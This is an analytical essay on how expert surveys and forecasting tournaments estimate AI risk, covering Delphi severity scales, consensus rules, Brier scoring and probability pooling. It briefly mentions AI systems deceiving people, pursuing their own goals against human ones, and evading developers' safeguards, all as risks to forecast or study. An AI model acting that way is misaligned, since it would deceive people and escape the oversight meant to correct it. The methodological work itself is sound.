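Fifty-eight experts dropped out, leaving 214 who finished all three rounds. Dropout can create a false impression of agreement if the people furthest from the majority are the most likely to leave. The panel size for each risk matches the number of experts who claimed expertise in it. This suggests that the team kept the early answers of people who left, which would limit the problem.

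The paper has 188 authors, many of whom were on the panel, and its acknowledgements name dozens of other participants. Readers can see who most of the experts were, but not who gave which answer. This is a good compromise because it lets experts answer candidly and still lets readers scrutinise the panel's membership.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people were eligible to rate lack of transparency but only 34 to rate environmental harm. This keeps out uninformed guesses. But people often choose a field because they think its problems are serious, so each risk may have had a panel inclined to rate it highly.

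All 272 experts could choose up to three top concerns from the full list, which gives a partial check on whether high severity ratings came only from specialists. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralisation second, with 23.5%. Both were also near the top for severity, so their ratings don't seem to come only from specialists. Overreliance on AI was eighth among the top concerns but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind for reasons other than severity, or that the severity scale left out something people care about.

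### A million deaths or $100 billion

To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels, and could spread them widely if very unsure. The scale described each level in ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
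| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

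The financial threshold for "catastrophic" is much easier to meet than the others. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society were flourishing. Another spread the $100 billion threshold over the five years and argued that AI-enabled financial scams already cost more than $20 billion a year. On that reading, a huge number of separate thefts add up to a catastrophe, which is close to certain. An expert who had an engineered pandemic in mind would give a far lower probability, and the published average combines both kinds of estimate.

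The scale's ratio of money to deaths is also inconsistent. The threshold for "catastrophic" pairs $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. The ratio is $10,000 per death at the top of "severe" and about $1 million at the top of "substantial". Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion don't belong to any level, because the team raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" after pilot testing and left the level below unchanged. One expert asked which category to use for such a loss.

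Saeri and colleagues admit these faults and reply that comparing 24 very different risks requires a common scale. That is true, but they could have asked for two probabilities at the top level, one for mass deaths and one for everything else. Each expert would have given only one more number per risk and scenario, and a funder who cares mainly about human survival could have used the result.

It is also unclear how much of the harm the experts should have attributed to AI. Vasco Grilo, replying to Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), the post that announced the study, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. He suggested that if they would hardly change, AI might just have become associated with dangers that already existed. Some of the experts' comments make this a reasonable worry. One expert called environmental harm a risk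 that was already severe without AI, but thought AI added significantly to it.

### Two scenarios

Experts rated severity twice, under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures aimed at AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address those risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for six of the risks, with the 95% confidence interval where the paper's main text reports one.

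| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
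| False information | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe within five years of at least 10%. With mitigations, five did: the first three in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. The interval for false information includes 10%, so the count of 18 is uncertain.

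An average can also hide disagreement within a group. Among 34 raters of environmental harm, a mean of 12% could arise because all of them said 12%, or because four were certain of catastrophe and 30 thought it impossible. The median would be 12% in the first case and zero in the second. The paper's main chart has the same weakness because it averages the experts' probability distributions, which mixes each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people.

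The study's website makes misreading more likely. MIT's *Delphi findings* describes the bars in its severity chart as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", but each expert divided points among all five severity levels instead of choosing one. A visitor could easily conclude that about a fifth of the experts expect a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, when the experts on average gave it about a one-in-five chance.

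Mitigations reduced the estimated probability for competitive dynamics by more than half, compared with about 44% for dangerous capabilities and 39% for power centralisation. This may not mean that competitive dynamics is the most tractable of the three, because the team kept the description of mitigations short and experts filled it in differently. One who wrote about misaligned AI was counting on slower AI progress and rules that force companies to secure their systems. Another, who wrote about the loss of human agency, imagined labels on AI content, takedowns and screens that offer users a choice. The first set of mitigations is far more ambitious, so the gap between the two scenarios partly reflects what each group of experts imagined.

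The study did not cover which mitigations would work or what they would cost. It would therefore give the funder in the earlier example, who was choosing between alignment and preventing human takeover, only half of the information needed for the decision. Even that half wouldn't fit, because neither category in the study corresponds exactly to takeover.

Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing American dam safety guidelines. They also say their figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The comparison with dams therefore needs independent evidence that these experts' probabilities are roughly right. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, makes a more modest claim in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that these are the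 things experts think are "worth paying attention to now".

### Why these are not extinction forecasts

The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and the 10% median for extinction or similar disempowerment in the 2024 AI Impacts survey describe very different events. Human extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the Delphi study's threshold for physical harm, and the study also counts disasters that kill nobody. The AI Impacts question had no deadline, while the Delphi study's covered five years.

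Estimates of the chance of a "catastrophe" depend on how the word is defined. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, it meant the deaths of about 800 million people, and estimates of the chance that AI would cause one by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Someone could accept one of those estimates and still consistently give a 20% chance of a $100 billion loss.

A reader also cannot add the 24 probabilities together, because the risks can overlap. Slattery told Burnham that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Suppose a company rushes out an unsafe model and criminals use it to shut down several countries' power grids. That one disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and governance failure. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the study's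 risks overlapped completely, the chance would be no higher than the largest of the 24 probabilities, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they caution against inferring one.

### How the study defined consensus

The team counted a vulnerability or responsibility item as a consensus when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median. For most risks, experts agreed that AI users and people affected by AI decisions are highly or extremely vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

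This rule is weaker than "90% agreement" sounds. If the median is 3, an expert who answers "minimally vulnerable" and one who answers "highly vulnerable" both count towards the consensus. To address this, a second condition requires a minimum share of answers to be exactly on the median, but the paper gives that share as more than 60% in the methods section and more than 50% in the supplement, and omits the condition from the figure captions. Suppose that of 20 experts, one chooses 1, three choose 3, eleven choose 4 and five choose 5. The median is 4, 95% of the answers are within a point of it, and 55% are exactly on it. This is a consensus under the rules in the captions and the supplement, but not under the rule in the methods section.

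The difference affects one of the main findings. Experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where an actor's median vulnerability was 5, compared with 14% where it was 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is extremely vulnerable. If they used only the 90% rule, that conclusion is convincing, because the rule counts three answers as agreement when the median is 3 (2, 3 and 4) but only two when it is 5 (4 and 5). If they also used the second condition, part of the contrast is automatic, because a median of 5 means that about half the answers or more are 5, which nearly satisfies that condition.

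The team set no consensus threshold for severity, since the experts had given probability distributions instead of single ratings.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement over vulnerability as largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed to which risks. They describe the disagreement over responsibility as largely normative, because it depends on how to assign blame along a chain of companies. On severity, the experts differed most about how much probability to assign to catastrophe. This disagreement was greater for risks with little precedent, such as misaligned AI and power centralisation.

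This sorting is useful, but the experts' comments don't fit it very well. Several disputes about vulnerability were conceptual, so more data wouldn't settle them. The team defined vulnerability as a combination of exposure (how far someone interacts with or depends on AI) and sensitivity (how much they would be harmed). One expert thought that AI users are sensitive to attacks on AI systems but not exposed to them, and so shouldn't count as highly vulnerable. Another said that regulators can't be vulnerable to governance failure because they are the ones who fail.

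The responsibility ratings contained a lot of empirical disagreement. Experts had to combine an actor's obligation, capability and causal influence in a single rating, and only obligation is mainly a matter of values. One expert wanted to shift responsibility for a polluted information environment away from developers of general-purpose AI, arguing that the panel had overestimated what developers can technically do about it, which engineers could test. If the team had asked for three separate ratings, it could have seen which part of responsibility the experts disagreed about.

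The comments on severity include at least one plausible crux. An expert on misaligned AI expected many narrow systems to cause a lot of moderate damage over the next five years. They therefore put less weight on the extremes than they would have if they expected a single superintelligence, which might be either safe or catastrophic. Someone who expects a single superintelligence could agree with every other claim this expert made and still fill in the severity scale very differently. Saeri and colleagues suggest addressing disagreements that remain after the Delphi rounds through adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design tests of their dispute together.

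### The question about AI welfare

One of the 24 risks was "AI welfare and rights", which concerns how people treat AI systems that might be sentient. The severity scale didn't cover harm to AI systems, since all ten of its areas concerned people, property, institutions or the environment. Experts were instructed to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it for AI systems "where appropriate". The lists of vulnerable actors and industries didn't include AI systems either.

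Experts answered different questions when rating this risk. One was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, people might cause suffering many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. Another focused mainly on the harmful decisions humans might make if they wrongly believed that AI systems had welfare. A third rated only general-purpose developers as vulnerable, because they would be responsible for creating a conscious being. A low rating from the first expert would mean that they thought sentience was very unlikely, while one from the second could mean that they expected people to behave sensibly.

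Averaging such answers doesn't produce a meaningful number. Saeri and colleagues recognised this from the comments, left the item out of their main charts, and warned readers not to interpret the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. Without the comments, they might have published the score like any other. Asking separately about harm to AI systems and harm to people who misjudge them would have removed much of the confusion, provided the scale for the first question had a column for AI systems.

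However, the paper's headline findings still include AI welfare as one of the 24 risks. According to the abstract, all 24 have more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

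## Forecasts that can be scored later

Suppose one expert in the Delphi study gave dangerous capabilities a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and another gave 2%. Readers have no good way to tell which expert has better judgement. If both had also forecast events over the next year or two, readers could compare those forecasts with what happened and see whether either expert's probabilities tend to be too high or too low. Scoring forecasts also discourages careless answers and makes it harder for experts to claim falsely afterwards that they saw an event coming.

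Scoring forecasts has worked in geopolitics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. By tracking accuracy, the organisers identified people and methods that did much better than simple baselines. Many superforecasters earned that title through their results in the tournament.

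### How the Brier score works

The Brier score measures how accurate a set of probability forecasts was. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions, so a lower score is better. Suppose three people forecast two events, and only the first one happens.

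| Forecaster | First event (happened) | Second event (didn't happen) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | (0.2² + 0.3²) ÷ 2 = 0.065 |
| B | 50% | 50% | (0.5² + 0.5²) ÷ 2 = 0.25 |
| C | 10% | 10% | (0.9² + 0.1²) ÷ 2 = 0.41 |

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* should expect a score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. They can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if they report what they believe. For example, a person who believes 70% should expect 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%.

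A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were, because anyone can score close to zero, the best possible result, by forecasting near-certain events. Critics once described the AI forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, as near chance. Metaculus replied that they must have either looked at a small subset of its questions or treated a Brier score of 0.207 as equivalent to a coin flip. Someone who forecasts 71% on every question and is right 71% of the time would also score about 0.207. This score is better than guessing, but a funder would want to know whether a simple rule could have matched it.

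### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, run by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, tried to bring this kind of accountability to existential risk. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022. About half were superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Everyone forecast the chances of extinction and of lesser catastrophes, and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions.

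In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger describes the four stages of the forecasting exercise. Participants first answered alone. They then worked in teams, with experts and superforecasters kept apart. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups could argue. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their numbers at each stage, and they wrote more than five million words of explanation.

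The organisers paid the people whose comments their teammates voted most useful. They also promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). For later dates, such as 2100, prizes for accuracy would come too late to motivate participants, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict each other's forecasts and score well if those predictions are close.

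Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, the two groups gave almost the same estimate, about 0.004%. Geological history gives forecasters a starting point for estimating natural risks, but they have nothing comparable for AI.

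Before the debate, the experts' median forecast for AI extinction was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end of the debate, the gap had fallen from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. Karger doesn't put much weight on this change, because other events during those months might have caused it.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect events to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. People without this bias could also produce this pattern, because someone who thinks the danger will come only from much more capable systems should expect the next two years to look ordinary.

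The mix of participants may also have widened the gap. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9%. Three superforecasters also told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks.

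For at least one funding decision, the choice between AI and nuclear war, the gap made no difference. Hadshar and the Institute found that in dividing an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups would give the largest share to AI. A funder choosing between kinds of AI work, though, would have learned very little.

Forecasters with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of scorers in each group, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though only five experts were in that top fifth. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because forecasters earn good reciprocal scores by predicting a group's answers, even if the whole group is mistaken. Superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting what other superforecasters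 would say, and many superforecasters know one another.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known outcomes by mid-2025. Participants had underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

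| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions and use the group averages as forecasts, the experts get a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

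The comparison is harsh because AI succeeded in all four cases. A person who gives 90% to every claim about AI progress would score 0.01 on this list but might do badly on one that included failures. Still, other evidence points the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a separate exercise from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and one panel of superforecasters made the largest errors.

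Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts made larger errors. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of green hydrogen was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

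Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend. An organiser who asks experts about next year's benchmark scores should therefore record the trend's prediction beside their answers, so that readers can tell whether the experts improved on it.

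The Institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views on long-range risk. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### A panel that answers again and again

Tournament participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. To follow opinions as they change, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run for three years. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A sample of the American public, largely people who took part in earlier studies, also answers, and the Institute weights their answers to match the national population.

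LEAP uses "expert" broadly. The 277 experts in its *Wave 2* (2025) were 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. LEAP's median expert forecast therefore comes from a different kind of group than the median AI expert forecast in the 2022 tournament.

The Institute describes the surveys as monthly, although the first eight waves took about 11 months. Each wave has its own theme, such as science, robotics or the use of AI to develop better AI. Some questions have a clear deadline, such as whether, by 2040, AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of mathematics problems).

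Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words of these explanations to find out why people expect fast or slow progress. It also reports that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Few readers will read 1.7 million words, so most depend on summaries. Wave 5 asked when AI would outperform superforecasters at forecasting. Afterwards, Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Institute's blog post had left out important qualifications from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone can check its complaint because the Institute published both the post and the report.

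A more serious error was in how the Institute reported one result. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked panelists to predict what percentage of their colleagues would say that each description fitted best. The Institute first reported the answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* report, a critic objected that this was a different question. Someone certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The Institute corrected the wording, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* acknowledged.

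### Three groups side by side

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Two of its questions used the time horizon, a measure of AI ability from the testing organisation METR. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it completes successfully 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out the three groups' answers:

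| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year with a 50% chance of an 80% time horizon of at least 8 hours (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share who expect AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Share who expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

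This layout shows that the order of the groups varies by subject. On relationships, the experts are closer to the public than to the superforecasters.

The wave also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages include only people who answered both times, so a change in the panel's membership can't explain the rise. The answers show how opinions changed, but they can't be scored for accuracy because no measurement will establish whether AI turned out to be an 8 or a 9.

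### AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100

LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding. The system must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the Institute's article gives a different definition, with top human performance as the standard on "the vast majority" of non-physical tasks.)

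Panelists first gave the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. They then gave the year they would expect this to happen, assuming it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The experts' figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because they give an 80% chance that AGI arrives at all and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it ever does. The 50% could easily be misquoted as the overall chance. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to be 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. That puts the unconditional date at around 2057, although combining medians in this way is only approximate.

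The wording probably pushes the date back further, because a majority of the panel might take years to agree that a system qualifies. The panel also lasts only three years, so unless the Institute extends it to 2050, nobody will be able to score the forecast as written.

### Scoring the forecast of 3.4 hours

When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a time horizon of 3.1 hours. This increase of 1.6 hours was 84% of the rise that the median expert had expected for the whole year.

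The forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. If it doubled at that pace from 8 May onwards, it would end the year at about 6.6 hours, almost twice the median forecast of 3.4 hours. Progress comes in jumps, so the time horizon could also stay where it is for months, and the median forecast could turn out to be very close. The question doesn't resolve until the end of December, but the forecast already looks more likely to be too low than too high.

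The Brier score can't be used to grade a median, because a person whose median is 3.4 hours thinks there is a 50% chance of a longer time horizon, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. A useful record also needs probabilities for other thresholds. If the Institute had asked for the chance that the time horizon would reach at least 3 hours in 2026, the Mythos result would have settled the answer as yes, unless METR revises its measurement. People who had answered 20%, 60% and 90% would get Brier scores of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.01.

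METR published the result three days before the survey closed, so anyone who answered after that could have seen it. To score individuals fairly, the Institute would need to separate these late answers from the earlier ones.

### Whether short-range accuracy supports long-range views

The case for trusting accurate forecasters on distant questions is that good judgement is partly a general skill. People who weigh evidence carefully, notice base rates and admit uncertainty should do better on most subjects, including AI risk. The near-zero correlations in the 2022 tournament don't refute this, because its short-range questions were a poor test. Before they were scored, Karger had noticed that the participants most and least worried about AI answered them similarly, so the outcomes could hardly favour either group. Many of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI.

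The case against relying on a forecaster's benchmark record is that benchmark questions test a different kind of judgment from questions about alignment. A person can predict next year's score on a mathematics test by extending a line on a graph. To judge whether alignment is hard, they have to decide whether a system that behaves well in testing will still behave well once it has power. A benchmark record is therefore useful evidence on the first of Carlsmith's six premises, which concerns timelines, but provides little evidence on alignment difficulty or disempowerment, where his reviewers disagreed most.

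In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070, which provides a rough check on how much timelines matter.

| Median probability of extinction by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about AGI | 2% | 0.225% |
| Assuming AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% |

Even after assuming AGI, the superforecasters gave only half the probability that the experts gave without that assumption. The second question also didn't specify that AI had to be the cause of extinction, so the superforecasters' figure for AI alone may be even lower. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is a good reason to discount their 2022 timelines, but correcting those timelines would leave most of the disagreement.

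A funder can use the scores for decisions that depend mainly on how fast AI improves, such as whether to pay for a research programme that needs 15 years to produce results. The scores are much less useful for choosing between work on alignment and work on preventing human takeover.

Organisers can reduce this problem by choosing short-range questions that are more directly related to the dispute. For example, they could ask whether developers will find a model evading their safeguards and, if so, whether they will withdraw it. These questions bear on Carlsmith's later premises and could resolve within a few years. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such questions by asking experts which near-term events would most change their estimates of AI risk.

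## Combining conflicting probabilities

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk looked for near-term questions that bear on their dispute. The sceptics among them put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, while the concerned group put it at 25%. Suppose a funder consults one expert with each view, trusts them equally and wants a single number to act on. That number will depend heavily on how the funder combines the two answers.

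### Two ways to average

The arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 25% is about 12.6%. The geometric mean of odds starts from the odds, which are 1 to 999 for 0.1% and 1 to 3 for 25%. The square root of 999 × 3 is about 55, so the pooled odds are about 1 to 55, which is a probability of about 1.8%, or a seventh of the arithmetic mean.

The arithmetic mean suits a funder who thinks one expert has the right probability but can't tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay that recommends this rule, gives the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know whom to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

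The geometric mean suits a funder who thinks that both experts have useful evidence and that an extreme answer reflects strong evidence. If the sceptic's estimate fell from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the arithmetic mean would barely move, from 12.55% to 12.50%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.8% to 0.06%. This is sensible if the sceptic has learned something decisive, but dangerous if the sceptic is overconfident. For example, if one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing today and another gives it one chance in a trillion, the geometric mean is about one in a million, even though the first engineer's estimate is reason enough not to drive across.

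Another advantage of the geometric mean is that if new evidence doubles both experts' odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds double too. With the arithmetic mean, averaging the two updated probabilities gives 20.1%, while doubling the odds of the old average gives 22.3%. The difference disappears if the funder also gives more weight to the concerned expert, who had thought the new evidence more likely.

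However, the geometric mean can change when an organiser divides an outcome into smaller parts. Suppose the sceptic's 0.1% consists of 0.01% for misaligned AI and 0.09% for human misuse, and the concerned expert's 25% consists of 24% and 1%. If the organiser takes the geometric mean of each of the three outcomes (misaligned AI, misuse and no catastrophe) and rescales the results to add up to 100%, the total chance of catastrophe is 0.9%, half the earlier figure, even though neither person has changed their mind. The arithmetic mean is 12.6% either way, which is a good reason to prefer it when a funder has to compare several kinds of risk.

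Forecasting records favour the geometric mean, but only slightly. In 2014, the statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions that about 1,300 people had answered, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. On 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved these scores to 0.116 and 0.122, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of rule. These results don't show which rule works better when experts differ by a factor of 250 about an event without precedent.

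Neither expert would accept either pooled number. The sceptic thinks 12.6% is more than 100 times too high, and the concerned expert thinks 1.8% is about 14 times too low. A pooled probability is what someone might believe after deciding how much to trust each expert, so calling it "the experts' view" misrepresents both.

*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) concludes that no pooling rule suits every occasion. A group may pool its opinions to brief a policymaker, to check its past accuracy or to make a decision, and a good rule for one purpose may be poor for another. An organiser who publishes a pooled number should therefore state what the number is for and which rule produced it.

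### Weighting by past accuracy

Both averages give the experts equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by how well they answer "seed" questions from their own field, to which the organiser knows the answers or soon will. For each unknown quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being below them.

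With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert did. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, while a badly overconfident expert whose counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001.

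A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving very wide ones. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and usually gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off. The pooled answer is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions.

For existential risk, the weights could matter as much as the pooling rule. The arithmetic mean would be 2.6% if the sceptic had nine times the concerned expert's weight, and 22.5% if the weights were reversed. No existential catastrophe has happened, so the seed questions would have to be about something else, and the choice of subject could determine who gets the most weight. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI benchmarks and worse on climate technology.

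Small probabilities are especially hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 100 unrelated events, and the true chance of each is 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, and the forecasts will then look accurate despite being too low by a factor of ten. Since short-range accuracy in the tournament barely correlated with views on long-range risk, weighting those participants by accuracy would probably have changed the pooled estimate very little, even if it made the estimate look more scientific.

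### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates (2022) argued that funders should pay more attention to the distribution of probabilities than to their average. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of premises adapted from Carlsmith's six, assuming that someone builds AGI. A computer then picked a random person's answer separately for each premise, multiplied the answers together, and repeated the process 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to explain why humans might see no sign of alien civilisations.

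The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was below 3% in about half of the 5,000 results and at least 50% in around one in 20. The arithmetic mean was 9.65% and the geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

Most results are low because one low probability is enough to make the product low. Suppose an argument has two premises, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three are below 10%, but the average is 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%. The method therefore reveals a lopsided distribution without lowering the average risk, and a funder who bets on the average should use Bates's 9.65%, not the 1.6%.

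Soares's point about framing applies here too. If both premises had to be true for humanity to survive, the four possible risks would be 99%, 91%, 91% and 19%, and most of the probability would be in high-risk worlds.

The main objection is that the method mixes answers from people with different views of the world. Suppose one respondent gives 10% to all six premises and another gives 99% to all six. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking each answer at random from the two respondents gives 64 equally likely combinations. The product is below 1% in 57 of them, and all but one of those 57 mix the two respondents' answers in a way that neither believes. The average across all 64 is 2.6%.

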